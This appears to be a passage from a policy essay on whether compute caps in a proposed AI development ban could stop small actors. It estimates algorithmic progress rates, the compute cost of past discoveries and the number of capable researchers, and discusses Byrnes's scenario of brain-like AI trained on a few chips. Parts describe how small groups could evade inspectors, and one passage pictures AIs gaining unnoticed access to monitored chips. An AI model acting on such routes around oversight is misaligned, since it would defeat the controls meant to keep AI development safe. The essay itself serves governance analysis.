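Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, used the 8-month halving time in a 2026 essay on restraining AI. Carlsmith writes that if a leading developer paused while a rogue actor carried on, a rogue with 10% of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% would catch up in about four and a half.

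If the computing power needed halves every 8 months, a rogue facing a tenfold gap would close it in 2.2 years, or 3.32 halvings. A hundredfold gap would take twice as long, 4.4 years. These estimates are considerably uncertain. With halving times of 5 to 14 months, the tenfold gap would take between 1.4 and 3.9 years to close, and the hundredfold gap between 2.8 and 7.8. At Ho's rate of tenfold a year, they would take one year and two years.

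A rogue with 1% of a leading company's compute is still not a small actor. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI has the capacity of roughly 700,000 H100s, and 1% of that is 7,000 chips, enough for a medium-sized company or a government. Someone with sixteen H100s, about 0.002% of that capacity, would need a little over ten years to catch up with the data centre by Carlsmith's method.

### Do the gains reach small runs?

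The formula applies one rate of improvement to runs of every size, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that big developers have gained far more from better methods than small ones have.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023 implied by Ho and colleagues' result. They removed innovations of those years from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the innovations had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all the tested changes together had reduced it 7.9-fold. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for untested changes, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold improvement at small scale.

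Most of the missing improvement seemed to come from changes that help more as runs get bigger. The main one was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The researchers extended that trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and got a total improvement of 3,360-fold. About 88% of it, measured in logarithms, came from the transformer and from a better rule for balancing the size of a model against the amount of text it is trained on.

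At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, methods may have improved only twentyfold over a decade, less than the 32-fold that hardware would have gained under Moore's law. This seems to favor a ban, because if better methods mainly help people with huge computers, a small actor can't simply wait for the computing requirement to fall.

But 16 H100s aren't small by the standards of these experiments. They perform 10^16 operations in under a second, and would need about nine days to reach the 2023 level of computation at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate the 3,360-fold improvement. In a year, they could do nearly 40 times that much computation. Even one gaming card could reach the 2023 level in about two years. Patel and Han's result has the same limitation, since a legal cluster could repeat their largest training run in about ten minutes. So a small actor would already have most of the benefit of the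 methods discovered up to 2023. The worry about scale applies better to later methods, which companies have developed on training runs a thousand times larger than a legal cluster could complete in a year.

The evidence for the effect is also limited. None of the experiments used more than about 10^18 FLOP, so extending the trend to 2023 means extrapolating across several orders of magnitude of compute, over which the trend could change. Ho finds the general idea persuasive but thinks the extrapolation goes far beyond the data.

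Scale could slow a small actor in a second way. Byrnes asks readers to imagine that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. Even if nobody had invented anything in between, the usual statistics would have shown a tenfold improvement in methods over those seven years, all of it from training bigger models. A cluster that stays the same size gets none of this kind of progress, so some unknown part of the threefold annual rate is irrelevant to a group stuck at 16 chips.

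One real example of catching up on small hardware supports a slower rate. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2, a well-known early language model. Seven years later, as Byrnes recounts, the programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, using eight H100s (half of a legal cluster) for three hours. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of six in the 600-fold drop in cost. The remaining factor of 100 works out at 1.9-fold a year, and at that rate 16 H100s would need about ten and a half years to close a 1,000-fold gap. This is a single example, and GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, but the result was achieved in practice.

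### What a ban would do to the rate

All the measured rates come from a period when companies were spending heavily on research and much of the field published its results. A ban like MIRI's would stop most of that. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause because fewer people would work on AI and they would have less compute for experiments.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, limits on compute would be especially damaging to research. An improvement that helps only at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test, or even make a small model worse, so a researcher without a large cluster might discard it.

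A ban would also leave followers without new leading models to match. Scher's high figures describe companies matching models that other companies had recently built. A small actor could use the same methods to catch up with the best open-weight model from before the ban, but to go further, it would have to make advances itself, without a stronger model to learn from. The sixtyfold rate is therefore a poor guide to how quickly someone could build a system more dangerous than any that already existed.

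If the ban cut the number of halvings per year by three quarters, every waiting time in the formula would be four times as long. For 16 H100s and a 1,000-fold gap, a wait of 6.3 years would become 25, and a wait of three years would become 12. The three-quarters cut is illustrative, because nobody has tried to restrict this research.

The slowdown may not be so large. If Ho is right that better data has driven most of the recent progress, a ban on algorithm research would miss some of the work behind it. Sorting and cleaning text could be hard to detect, and people would keep their copies of datasets that had already been published. MIRI says its agreement would limit improvements in data only to some extent. However, Patel and Han note that most of the datasets they tested were selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering such an archive can bring only limited gains. AI systems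 that can do research themselves could also speed up progress again.

Better hardware could also shorten the wait for home computers. The treaty's limit is in H100-equivalents, so buying newer chips wouldn't entitle anyone to more computing power, but gaming cards could keep improving. Byrnes cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows by 30% a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, the wait for a gaming card would fall from ten years to about eight.

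Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, and perhaps for much longer. For a pause lasting decades, he considers the difficulty of restricting algorithms a serious and potentially fatal obstacle. The estimated rates of progress are consistent with this view. Even at 1.9-fold a year, which is slow by these standards, the compute requirement falls by a factor of about 600 in ten years and nearly 400,000 in twenty.

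### Why the limits would have to keep falling

A fixed limit on training gets weaker as methods improve. MIRI expected this to begin before the treaty took effect. Its staff imagined a delay of one or two years and warned that models trained with 10^24 FLOP by then could be much more capable than the ones they knew.

MIRI describes its two main thresholds as gambles. The ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP is a bet that nobody could train a superintelligence within that limit using methods from before the agreement. Inspectors are meant to keep newer methods out of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not be inspected, and the bet there is that even methods developed illegally after the agreement wouldn't be enough to train a superintelligence.

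If the limits were exactly right on the first day, regulators would still have to divide them by g every year to keep the same level of protection.

| Change | At 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training falls from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| Limit on private clusters falls from 16 H100s to one | 2.5 years | 1.2 years | 8 months |
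| Limit on private clusters falls to one gaming card | 4 years | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |

If the first limits were a hundred times stricter than necessary, regulators could leave them unchanged for 4.2 years if the computing requirement fell threefold a year, or for 13 months if it fell sixtyfold. This margin of safety is the best argument for setting the limits low. Because the danger level is unknown and the requirement might fall tenfold a year, a limit of 16 chips is much less strict than it can seem when compared with Grok 4, which would take 1,000 years to train on that many chips. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake.

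The limits on training are easier to lower than the limit on how many chips people can own without monitoring. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's members change the training thresholds at any time, and applying a new threshold at a monitored data centre is mostly paperwork. Barnett points out that progress also makes it possible to train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. Lowering the legal limit would not stop that training by itself. If the chip limit fell from 16 to five, officials would have to find people who had lawfully bought eight or ten and persuade them to hand some over.

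Regulators would also have to decide when to lower the limit on cluster size without knowing how fast secret research was progressing. Approved projects would use approved methods, so their results would reveal little about what a clandestine group had discovered. If officials waited for proof that the old limit was unsafe, that proof might come only after someone had built a dangerous model. They would have to lower the limit early, based on a guess, and justify the change to annoyed owners whose clusters had previously been considered harmless.

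The limits would eventually affect ordinary users. MIRI chose a threshold of 10^22 FLOP partly so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by mistake. A single gaming card would have to run continuously for about 19 months to reach that threshold, but only about two months to reach 10^21 FLOP.

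## Could a small group find a breakthrough with little computing power?

The catch-up formula assumes somebody keeps finding better methods. Until now, a large, rich and mostly open field has found them. Under a ban, a small actor could wait for other people to break the rules and publish, or do the research alone. Discovering a method can take far less hardware than using it to the full, so a cluster too small to train a leading model may still be large enough to find a way to train one with less computing power.

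### What past discoveries cost

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing power researchers used to develop the methods behind two strong open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers used, including those carried over from earlier versions. For each one, he added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it. Where he could, he also recorded the total speed of the researchers' hardware.

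The table converts some of his totals into time on a legal cluster, at the speed the treaty's drafters assumed.

| Innovation | Purpose | Operations in the original experiments | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2015) | Splits text into reusable pieces of words | 9 × 10^18 | 9 minutes |
| Transformer (2017) | Network design behind today's language models | 4 × 10^19 | 42 minutes |
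| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up the transformer's central calculation | 6 × 10^20 | 11 hours |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Balance the size of a model against its training text | 1.05 × 10^23 | 76 days |
| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | Saves memory when a model handles long texts | 1.56 × 10^23 | 113 days |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several pieces of text at once | 3.85 × 10^23 | 9 months |

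Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under various limits. A cap of eight H100s, half the treaty's allowance, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap on total operations at the level OpenAI used to train GPT-2. He concluded that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the improvement of algorithms.

The treaty's limits are looser than that. In Barnett's full list, 24 of the 36 innovations took less than 10^22 FLOP, the treaty's reporting threshold, and none took as much as 10^24. These totals cover all the experiments in a paper, but the treaty's limits apply to each run separately, so even more of the research could have stayed below the reporting threshold. The treaty would still forbid much of this research, but inspectors watching for large training runs wouldn't see it.

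The results for hardware are similar. Barnett identified the hardware used for 23 of the innovations, and 15 of those needed no more than the capacity of 16 H100s. That cap would mostly have blocked discoveries that help people with big clusters. Of the eight innovations that needed more, seven were ways to spread a large training run over many chips, which are of little use to a group with 16. The eighth, ZeRO-Offload, helps a few chips train a model that doesn't fit in their own memory, and its inventors exceeded the cap by only about 1%.

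These figures may understate how much computing power discovery takes. Ten of the 13 innovations with no hardware figure took more than 10^22 FLOP, so the missing cases are mostly those that used the most computing power. Barnett also counted only what researchers reported, and people rarely publish their failures. Other groups often did the compute-intensive work of checking that a method still helped in larger models. The list also contains only ideas that succeeded. A researcher in 2017 would have seen the transformer among hundreds of other promising ideas that needed little computing power, most of them now forgotten.

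The computation needed for discoveries has also been growing. Among innovations that took a meaningful amount, it grew about 2.5-fold a year. Only one of the ten innovations from before 2020 took more than 10^22 FLOP, compared with seven of the eight from 2024. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation would take about 10^24 FLOP, on hardware equal to roughly 1,000 H100s, which would put it out of a small actor's reach.

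However, the trend may reflect how much computing power researchers had more than how much they needed, because people design experiments around the chips they have. Barnett thinks that under a cap they would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. He also thinks strict caps could push researchers towards methods that suit AI systems trained on little hardware. That would work against a ban, because these are the methods a small actor most needs.

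### The transformer

The transformer is the most famous discovery of the past decade made with little computing power. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for translating text. The usual networks of the time processed a sentence one word after another, so the calculation for the fiftieth word had to wait for the forty-ninth. A transformer scores how relevant every word is to every other word, then uses those scores to combine information from the whole sentence. During training, it can do this for all the words at once, which suits chips that perform thousands of calculations in parallel.

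The paper's eight authors all did the work at Google. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed the basic idea, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first versions, and Noam Shazeer contributed the form of the central calculation. According to the paper, Niki Parmar tuned and evaluated "countless model variants". The team trained its models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. By Barnett's figures, that machine had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100.

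The smaller model took 12 hours to train and the larger one took three and a half days. The larger model beat every earlier system at translating English into German, and used less than a third as much computation as the best of them. A legal cluster could repeat the larger model's training run in about 24 minutes.

So a small group with modest hardware can make a discovery that transforms the field. It is harder to establish how much the transformer improved efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimated that it cut the compute needed for a given performance 7.2-fold, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. A 7.2-fold cut equals about two years of average progress in one step. Scher and colleagues use this example to explain why their treaty restricts research. Regulators could see a steady improvement coming and lower their limits in time, but a sudden jump might give little warning.

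Gundlach and colleagues estimated much larger savings in computing power. They found that the transformer reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about 77 at training sizes typical of 2017. At sizes typical of 2023, the factor was 352 for the transformer as people first scaled it. The two groups' estimates differ largely because their assumptions differ. In Ho and colleagues' equation, the transformer reduces the prediction error by a fixed percentage at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues let the two designs improve at different rates as training runs grew, and the transformer's advantage increased steadily.

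On the second account, much of the transformer's value didn't exist yet when its inventors published it. Other people created that value by building bigger models. DeepSeek-V3 took about 130,000 times as much computation as the larger translation model, and Grok 4 took about 22 million times as much. The original machine, running at full speed, would need nearly 200,000 years to train Grok 4, so without access to anything bigger, its owners would have had only an excellent translator.

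A small group could plausibly discover a method as important as the transformer, but a state with a large data centre would get most of the benefit. Such a discovery is dangerous mainly if the group publishes it or passes it on. To build dangerous AI itself, the group would need a method that helps enormously on a small cluster, and the past decade has produced few of those. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separated improvements that work at any scale from those that depend on large amounts of computing power. The improvements that worked at any scale reduced the computing power needed by at most a factor of 3.5, and the most valuable improvements were among those that depended on scale.

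Closing the 1,000-fold gap between a legal cluster and Grok 4 would take five or six improvements that each cut the computing needed by a factor of 3.5, even if their savings multiplied in full, which they usually don't. When Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of improvements one at a time, the separate savings multiplied to a factor of 21.7. Used together, the same improvements cut computing by only a factor of 7.9.

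### Would the finders know what they had?

A small group could train a series of small models of increasing size to see whether a method's advantage grows, so that it doesn't discard a method that helps only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests that this can succeed. Their experiments showed the transformer's growing lead over the older design, even though their largest transformer had only 29 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. A legal cluster could repeat one of their largest runs in about a minute.

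Gundlach and colleagues knew what to look for, though, since they were comparing two well-known designs with years of published advice on how to train them. Someone testing a new design has no such advice, and a single bad setting can hide a good idea. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with an older training procedure when they used large batches of data, even though other researchers have shown that careful tuning nearly removes that procedure's disadvantage. They also admit that better settings might have improved the older network. If experts can't be sure that their comparison of two well-known designs is fair, a lone researcher testing a new architecture will often misjudge it.

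Small errors in the measured trend also become large when extrapolated. Suppose a new method saves a factor of 2 at one size and a factor of 3 with ten times the compute. If the advantage kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 50 after eight tenfold increases. If the second factor were really 2.5, it would reach only about 12. To find out, the researcher would have to run a large test, which is the activity most likely to attract inspectors under a ban.

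### What people achieve with a few chips today

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is a good example of research on small hardware. Contestants use eight H100 GPUs to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, to a fixed prediction error as fast as they can. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, Andrej Karpathy's starting code from 2024 took the equivalent of 45 minutes. By January 2025 the record was about three minutes, and later that year it fell to two minutes and 20 seconds.

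In October 2026 Herman Brunborg cut the training time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, making training about 400 times faster than at the start. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes his method, which retrieves hints based on n-grams, or short runs of consecutive pieces of text, and supplies them to the model. This one idea made training six times as fast, an unusually large jump. Many people had worked on the earlier records he lists, most of which saved one or two percent, and one came simply from installing a newer version of the software.

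The contest is evidence that small groups could still make progress under a ban. It uses half of a legal cluster, each attempt now takes seconds, and inspectors who counted chips would find nothing wrong. Some of the improvements also work outside the contest. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as writing that many of the changes that let him match the full GPT-2 for $73 came from the contest's code.

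But a method that reaches GPT-2's level faster won't necessarily help train a more capable model. Brunborg's hints may well be an example. A tiny model has little room to memorise which words usually follow which, so a lookup table should help it a lot, but a large model learns most of those patterns by itself. The contest also measures training time, so some of its gains come from using the chips more fully, not from reducing the number of operations.

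Ho and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results. They found no compelling evidence that an extremely small model trained with every modern method could match a much larger one, even though a simple extrapolation of their trend suggests enormous savings in computing power.

The Tiny Recursive Model is a more surprising result. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, published it alone in October 2025, in a paper called *Less is More*. The model has about seven million weights. It makes a rough guess at the answer to a puzzle, then improves the guess by running it through the same small network repeatedly. It solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids, and 8% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. Several well-known language models of the time that had more than 10,000 times as many weights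 did worse, though the best ones, such as Grok 4, scored higher. Training the Tiny Recursive Model for these puzzles took about three days on four H100s.

One person with four chips trained a model that outscored some of the big laboratories' models on a test of reasoning. But the model can only fill in grids, so its score doesn't show that superintelligence could fit on a laptop. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it on puzzles of the kind it would face, with separate versions for Sudoku and mazes. It can't read a sentence or write a program. At two bytes per weight, the whole network is about 14 megabytes, smaller than many phone apps, so it couldn't hold much knowledge of the world however well it reasoned.

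Narrow programs don't threaten a ban, even when they outperform people, as pocket calculators and chess programs do. The danger comes from systems that are good at nearly everything, including research, persuasion and programming. Nobody has shown that the Tiny Recursive Model's technique works in such systems. Somebody might combine it with a language model and get something much better, and a small-scale test would take little computing power. The Tiny Recursive Model is therefore a good reason to expect surprises from small groups, but weak evidence about how large the surprises will be.

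### The experiments nobody publishes

A record-breaking run takes seconds or minutes, but finding the recipe for it can take thousands of runs. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, published in May 2026 by the AI company Prime Intellect, gives rough figures for this search in one part of the contest. The company had two AI coding agents try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible, changing only the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and some related settings.

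Over two weeks the agents made about 10,000 training runs, using around 14,000 hours on H200 chips, which calculate about as fast as H100s. The average run took less than an hour and a half on one chip. The agents reduced the human record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2%. If somebody published only the winning run, readers would see about one ten-thousandth of the computation used to find it.

As a pessimistic illustration, suppose the same ratio applied to the transformer, so that its inventors used 10,000 times as much computation as Barnett counted. A legal cluster would need about nine and a half months to perform the resulting 4 × 10^23 FLOP, so a patient group could still make the discovery. The true ratio is probably much smaller, because Barnett's figure already includes all the experiments in the paper, and Prime Intellect found that its agents wasted a good deal of effort repeating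 searches around the same settings and dropping methods before testing them properly. The 14,000 hours would take 16 H100s about five weeks.

A shortage of hardware therefore wouldn't prevent a small group from doing useful research on today's kind of AI. The group would have to run smaller experiments, and each mistake would use up a larger share of its computing power, but people who know which experiments to run are probably scarcer than hardware.

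### How many people could do it?

Estimates of how many people have the skills to improve AI algorithms differ by a factor of a hundred or more. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the number in the hundreds or low thousands, based on the staff of the top companies. It adds that a cautious estimate could be much higher, since there are tens of millions of software engineers. Scher and colleagues estimate thousands or tens of thousands.

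The estimates differ partly because improving AI takes several different skills. Many of the best-paid people at AI companies know how to keep 100,000 chips working together. A group with 16 chips can do without that skill, but it needs someone who can think of a better method and test it honestly on a small model. Some university researchers who have never worked at a large company can do that, so a count based on company staff would miss them.

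The 36 innovations suggest that the teams can be very small. Shazeer alone wrote the paper behind SwiGLU, a component of Llama 3, and a legal cluster could run its experiments in about ten hours. Two university researchers wrote the paper on AdamW, a widely used optimizer, and another two wrote the one on RMSNorm, a method for keeping the numbers inside a network in a sensible range. But these are small improvements, and Barnett credits 29 of the 36 innovations to industry. Even Shazeer was working at Google, with expert colleagues and as many chips as he was likely to need.

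If the true number is in the low thousands, governments could both keep track of these people and pay them to work on something harmless, as *If Anyone Builds It* suggests and as the United States did for former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. Paying tens of thousands would be expensive but possible, while paying millions would be absurd, although most of those millions have never come up with a new training method and never will.

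### Working illegally and alone

A ban would also weaken researchers' incentives. They currently improve AI for salaries, publications, their colleagues' admiration and the pleasure of seeing a system work. Someone working in secret would have only that pleasure. According to If Anyone Builds It, making the research illegal would probably deter almost everyone who might otherwise do it, because most people don't want to break the law when there are real consequences. Governments could also require a licence to share or publish results.

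This claim rests on argument rather than measurement, and it has exceptions. Some prominent researchers and executives have said that the destruction of humanity would be acceptable for the sake of progress. The threat of prison might not deter them, but losing their funding and collaborators would slow them down.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gains they could measure up to 2023 to the move to the transformer, with gains measured on a logarithmic scale. They describe progress as long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture. Suppose, for illustration, that the whole open field makes one discovery of that size every ten years. If the rate of discovery is proportional to the number of researchers and 1% of them carry on in secret, they would wait an average of 1,000 years for such a discovery.

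Cutting the number of researchers may delay a breakthrough less than proportionally, because researchers in a crowded field duplicate each other's work. Perhaps a hundred times as many people make only ten times as many discoveries. In that case, the wait for a breakthrough grows with the square root of the reduction in researchers, so a hundredfold reduction makes the wait only ten times longer.

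| Share of researchers who carry on | Average wait if discovery is proportional to numbers | Average wait if it follows the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 years | 32 years |
| 1% | 1,000 years | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 10,000 years | 316 years |

Even with an average wait of 100 years, the chance of at least one discovery within 30 years is about 26% if discoveries arrive at random. But on most of the assumptions above, a single discovery the size of the transformer wouldn't make 16 chips dangerous. The calculation also assumes that hidden researchers are as productive as open ones, and the chance is lower if they are less productive. It leaves out any help from AI systems, which could make discoveries come sooner.

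Researchers working in secret would probably be much less productive. They couldn't present an idea at a conference and learn that someone had already tried it. They couldn't read their rivals' new results, hire a specialist without risking exposure, or ask a company with 10,000 chips to check whether a method scales. New students would have little reason to enter a banned field, so after a decade or two there might be few people left with recent practical experience.

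Good evidence on how isolation affects AI research is scarce, but Prime Intellect's experiment offers a hint. In the first round, its two agents searched separately. One spent more of its time reading public code and proposals, and got down to 3,100 steps. The other mostly reread its own notes and got down only to 3,296. Prime Intellect thinks this difference in access to ideas explains much of the gap. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on its starting point. Their later records relied heavily on methods that human contestants had just published.

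In a larger comparison, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, 18 AI models made 153 separate attempts, and the best closed about 82% of the distance to the human record. That record belongs to a community whose members copy and improve each other's work. The result suggests that open exchange works better than separate searches, but software agents aren't people, and a talented person might cope with isolation much better.

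### What a ban can't take back

A secret group could start from published research. All 36 of Barnett's innovations are in published papers, many with working code, and anyone can keep a copy. Published papers also contain thousands of ideas that their authors never tested properly, or tested on hardware far worse than a legal cluster. A patient researcher could spend years going through them, even if no new papers came out. Even a well-studied problem can have large improvements left to find. Brunborg's sixfold improvement came in a contest that many skilled people had already worked on for more than two years.

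A list of known experts would also be incomplete. Several contestants whose methods helped Prime Intellect's agents appear in its acknowledgements only under usernames. Aidan Gomez, one of the transformer's eight authors, was a University of Toronto student interning at Google. A government listing dangerous researchers in 2016 would very likely have left him out.

Any particular outsider is very unlikely to find something important, but the chance that at least one will is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many are trying and failed attempts leave no record. Gomez had seven experienced colleagues and a company that could test the idea on ever larger models. An outsider who got an impressive result on a small model under a ban would have no lawful way to find out whether it held up on larger ones.

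## Might a different kind of AI need only one computer?

Researchers using today's methods have to worry about scale, because a technique that works on a small model may fail on a big one. A different kind of AI might not need a big model. Steven Byrnes thinks somebody will eventually find such an AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that a few people with a few chips could then get from an obscure research project to superintelligence within two years. "Foom" is slang for an AI going from unimpressive to superintelligent in a very short time, and Byrnes expects doom to follow.

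This view is unpopular. Byrnes himself estimates that more than 95% of people who work on AI safety and governance expect superintelligence to develop fairly smoothly from today's language models.

### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes points out that language models in 2025 couldn't build a company without human help, from writing the business plan to reaching a billion dollars a year in revenue. A few people have done this, so some way of learning makes it possible. He doesn't think language models ever will, however large they get, because most of their ability comes from imitating human text.

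Byrnes's evidence that a better method exists is the human brain. Humans all have roughly the same brain design, and with it they invented farming, science and rockets, none of which had much to do with survival on the African savannah. The instructions for building the brain have to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Byrnes thinks most of this ability comes from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with around six layers of cells. Since similar tissue handles vision, language and planning, he infers that it runs one general learning procedure, a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". Nobody knows what the procedure is. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about the cortex, but the simulations built on them are still rudimentary.

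Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run an AI of this kind at human level and human speed, and could also train it from scratch. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation used for leading language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10^22. A gaming card with a fifth of an H100's capacity would need about three years to do this training, and a legal cluster of 16 H100s would need about 15 days. In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks.

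Byrnes then guesses that 0 to 30 person-years of work would turn the first impressive version into superintelligence. This figure leaves out the work of finding the method and getting it to do anything impressive, which he considers the hard part. People have already spent decades and billions of dollars on that work, and in 2025 he guessed that it would take another 5 to 25 years.

Byrnes expects the last stretch to be short because a brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself from the beginning. A language model acquires human knowledge easily but then has trouble going beyond it. He compares a brain-like AI to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far past that took little more. Developers could also make a human-level AI bigger or faster, or run many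 copies that share what they learn. Developers who got stuck on a detail could look it up in 100,000 neuroscience papers.

Thirty people could do 30 person-years of work in one year. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, estimates millions of person-years for the same progress from irrelevant to superintelligent AI. Byrnes thinks this progress would take two years at most, and wouldn't rule out it happening within a week, during a single training run.

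### What would be left for inspectors to watch

Byrnes thinks that once the method was known, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence. He therefore expects it to be "only marginally helpful" for governments to know where the big data centres are and what code they run. Inspectors use the size of a training run as a sign of danger, so they would be looking in the wrong place if a dangerous run fit on ten chips in somebody's office. MIRI's draft treaty would require approval for a run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP, but the owner of a legal cluster could start one without asking.

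The treaty's other defence is to restrict research. Byrnes thinks progress towards the new method will come from people who experiment with toy models and publish the results, and he considers regulating them too unlikely to be worth discussing. He also thinks campaigners accidentally help these researchers. The campaigns are mostly about language models, and someone working on a replacement can truthfully say that they don't like language models either. Many of these researchers describe their work as making AI more robust or easier to control, and Byrnes thinks most of them sincerely believe it.

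But he was writing about the politics of 2025. Governments that had signed a treaty like MIRI's draft would already have accepted restrictions he considered hopeless. The draft covers better methods for general-purpose AI of any kind, but its inspectors would still need a way to tell a dangerous toy model from thousands of harmless ones.

Controls on chips would also matter more after training than Byrnes's phrase suggests. If one gaming card can run one human-level AI at human speed, then 16 H100s can run about 80. Eighty tireless experts would make a formidable research team, but Byrnes pictures superintelligence as more like a million very fast geniuses who can read each other's minds. He expects the world to have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level copies by the time such an AI arrives. Under a ban, most of those chips would be at monitored sites, and the 80 AIs would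 have to gain access to them without anyone noticing.

### How much computing does a brain do?

Byrnes's hardware guess depends on how much calculation the brain performs, which nobody knows how to measure directly. The most thorough attempt to estimate it is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods:

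- Count the signals that pass between brain cells each second, and estimate how many operations a computer would need to imitate each one.
- Take a part of the brain whose job is fairly well understood, such as the retina, find out what a computer needs to do the same job, and scale up.
- Use the physical minimum of energy that it takes to erase a bit of information, together with the brain's energy supply, to set an upper limit.
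- Compare how fast information moves around inside a brain and inside a computer.

The first method gave a range of about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He warned that this software might be very hard to create. He put the probability that more than 10^21 would be necessary below 10%.

His middle figure, 10^15 FLOP per second, is also the useful speed of one H100, according to the treaty's drafters. A brain running at that speed would perform about 6 × 10^23 operations over 20 years of growing up (about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds), which is below the treaty's absolute ceiling of 10^24. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on *Foom & Doom 1*, used a slightly lower figure of 3 × 10^23. He estimated that this much computing cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost around $30,000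 five years later.

| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Operations in 20 years | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 6 × 10^21 | 5 days | 1 year |
| 10^15 | 6 × 10^23 | 15 months | 100 years |
| 10^17 | 6 × 10^25 | 125 years | 10,000 years |
| 10^21 | 6 × 10^29 | Over a million years | 100 million years |

Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10^22 FLOP corresponds to a brain running at about 3 × 10^13 FLOP per second, near the bottom of the range. At Carlsmith's middle figure, a gaming card would take a century, but a legal cluster would still be fast enough. At 10^17 FLOP per second, both would be too slow.

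Multiplying by 20 years is also a crude way to estimate training. Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to do what a brain does, and the multiplication assumes that developers have a training method as efficient as a child's learning. Newborn babies also benefit from hundreds of millions of years of evolution. If developers had to repeat much of evolution's search, they would need far more computing power than any figure in the table, except perhaps the last. Greenblatt gives this possibility some weight, but less than the lifetime figure, because evolution seems to have been very inefficient.

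Memory is another problem. By a common estimate, an adult brain has around 150 trillion connections between cells. Storing one byte for each would take 150 terabytes, more than a hundred times what 16 H100s hold. A gaming card would be enough only if most of those connections were redundant, or at least stored much less than a byte each.

The brain proves that a physical system can learn this well on about 20 watts. It doesn't prove that a graphics card, which works very differently, could learn as efficiently. So there is strong evidence that a better method exists, but Byrnes's claim that it needs only one gaming card is an informed guess. A ban with a limit of 16 chips would be at risk of failing even if his estimate were too low by a factor of 20.

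### An older dispute about small teams

People were arguing about this long before language models. In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a small team might build an AI that could improve its own design, with each improvement making it better at finding the next, until it far surpassed the rest of the world. Hanson thought intelligence was mostly a matter of having many useful tools and pieces of knowledge. He expected different projects to develop different pieces and to buy or copy one another's, so no single project would get far ahead.

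Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky about the small team and the sudden jump, but thinks self-improvement is unnecessary. He argues that an AI good enough at research to redesign itself would already be good enough at everything else to be dangerous.

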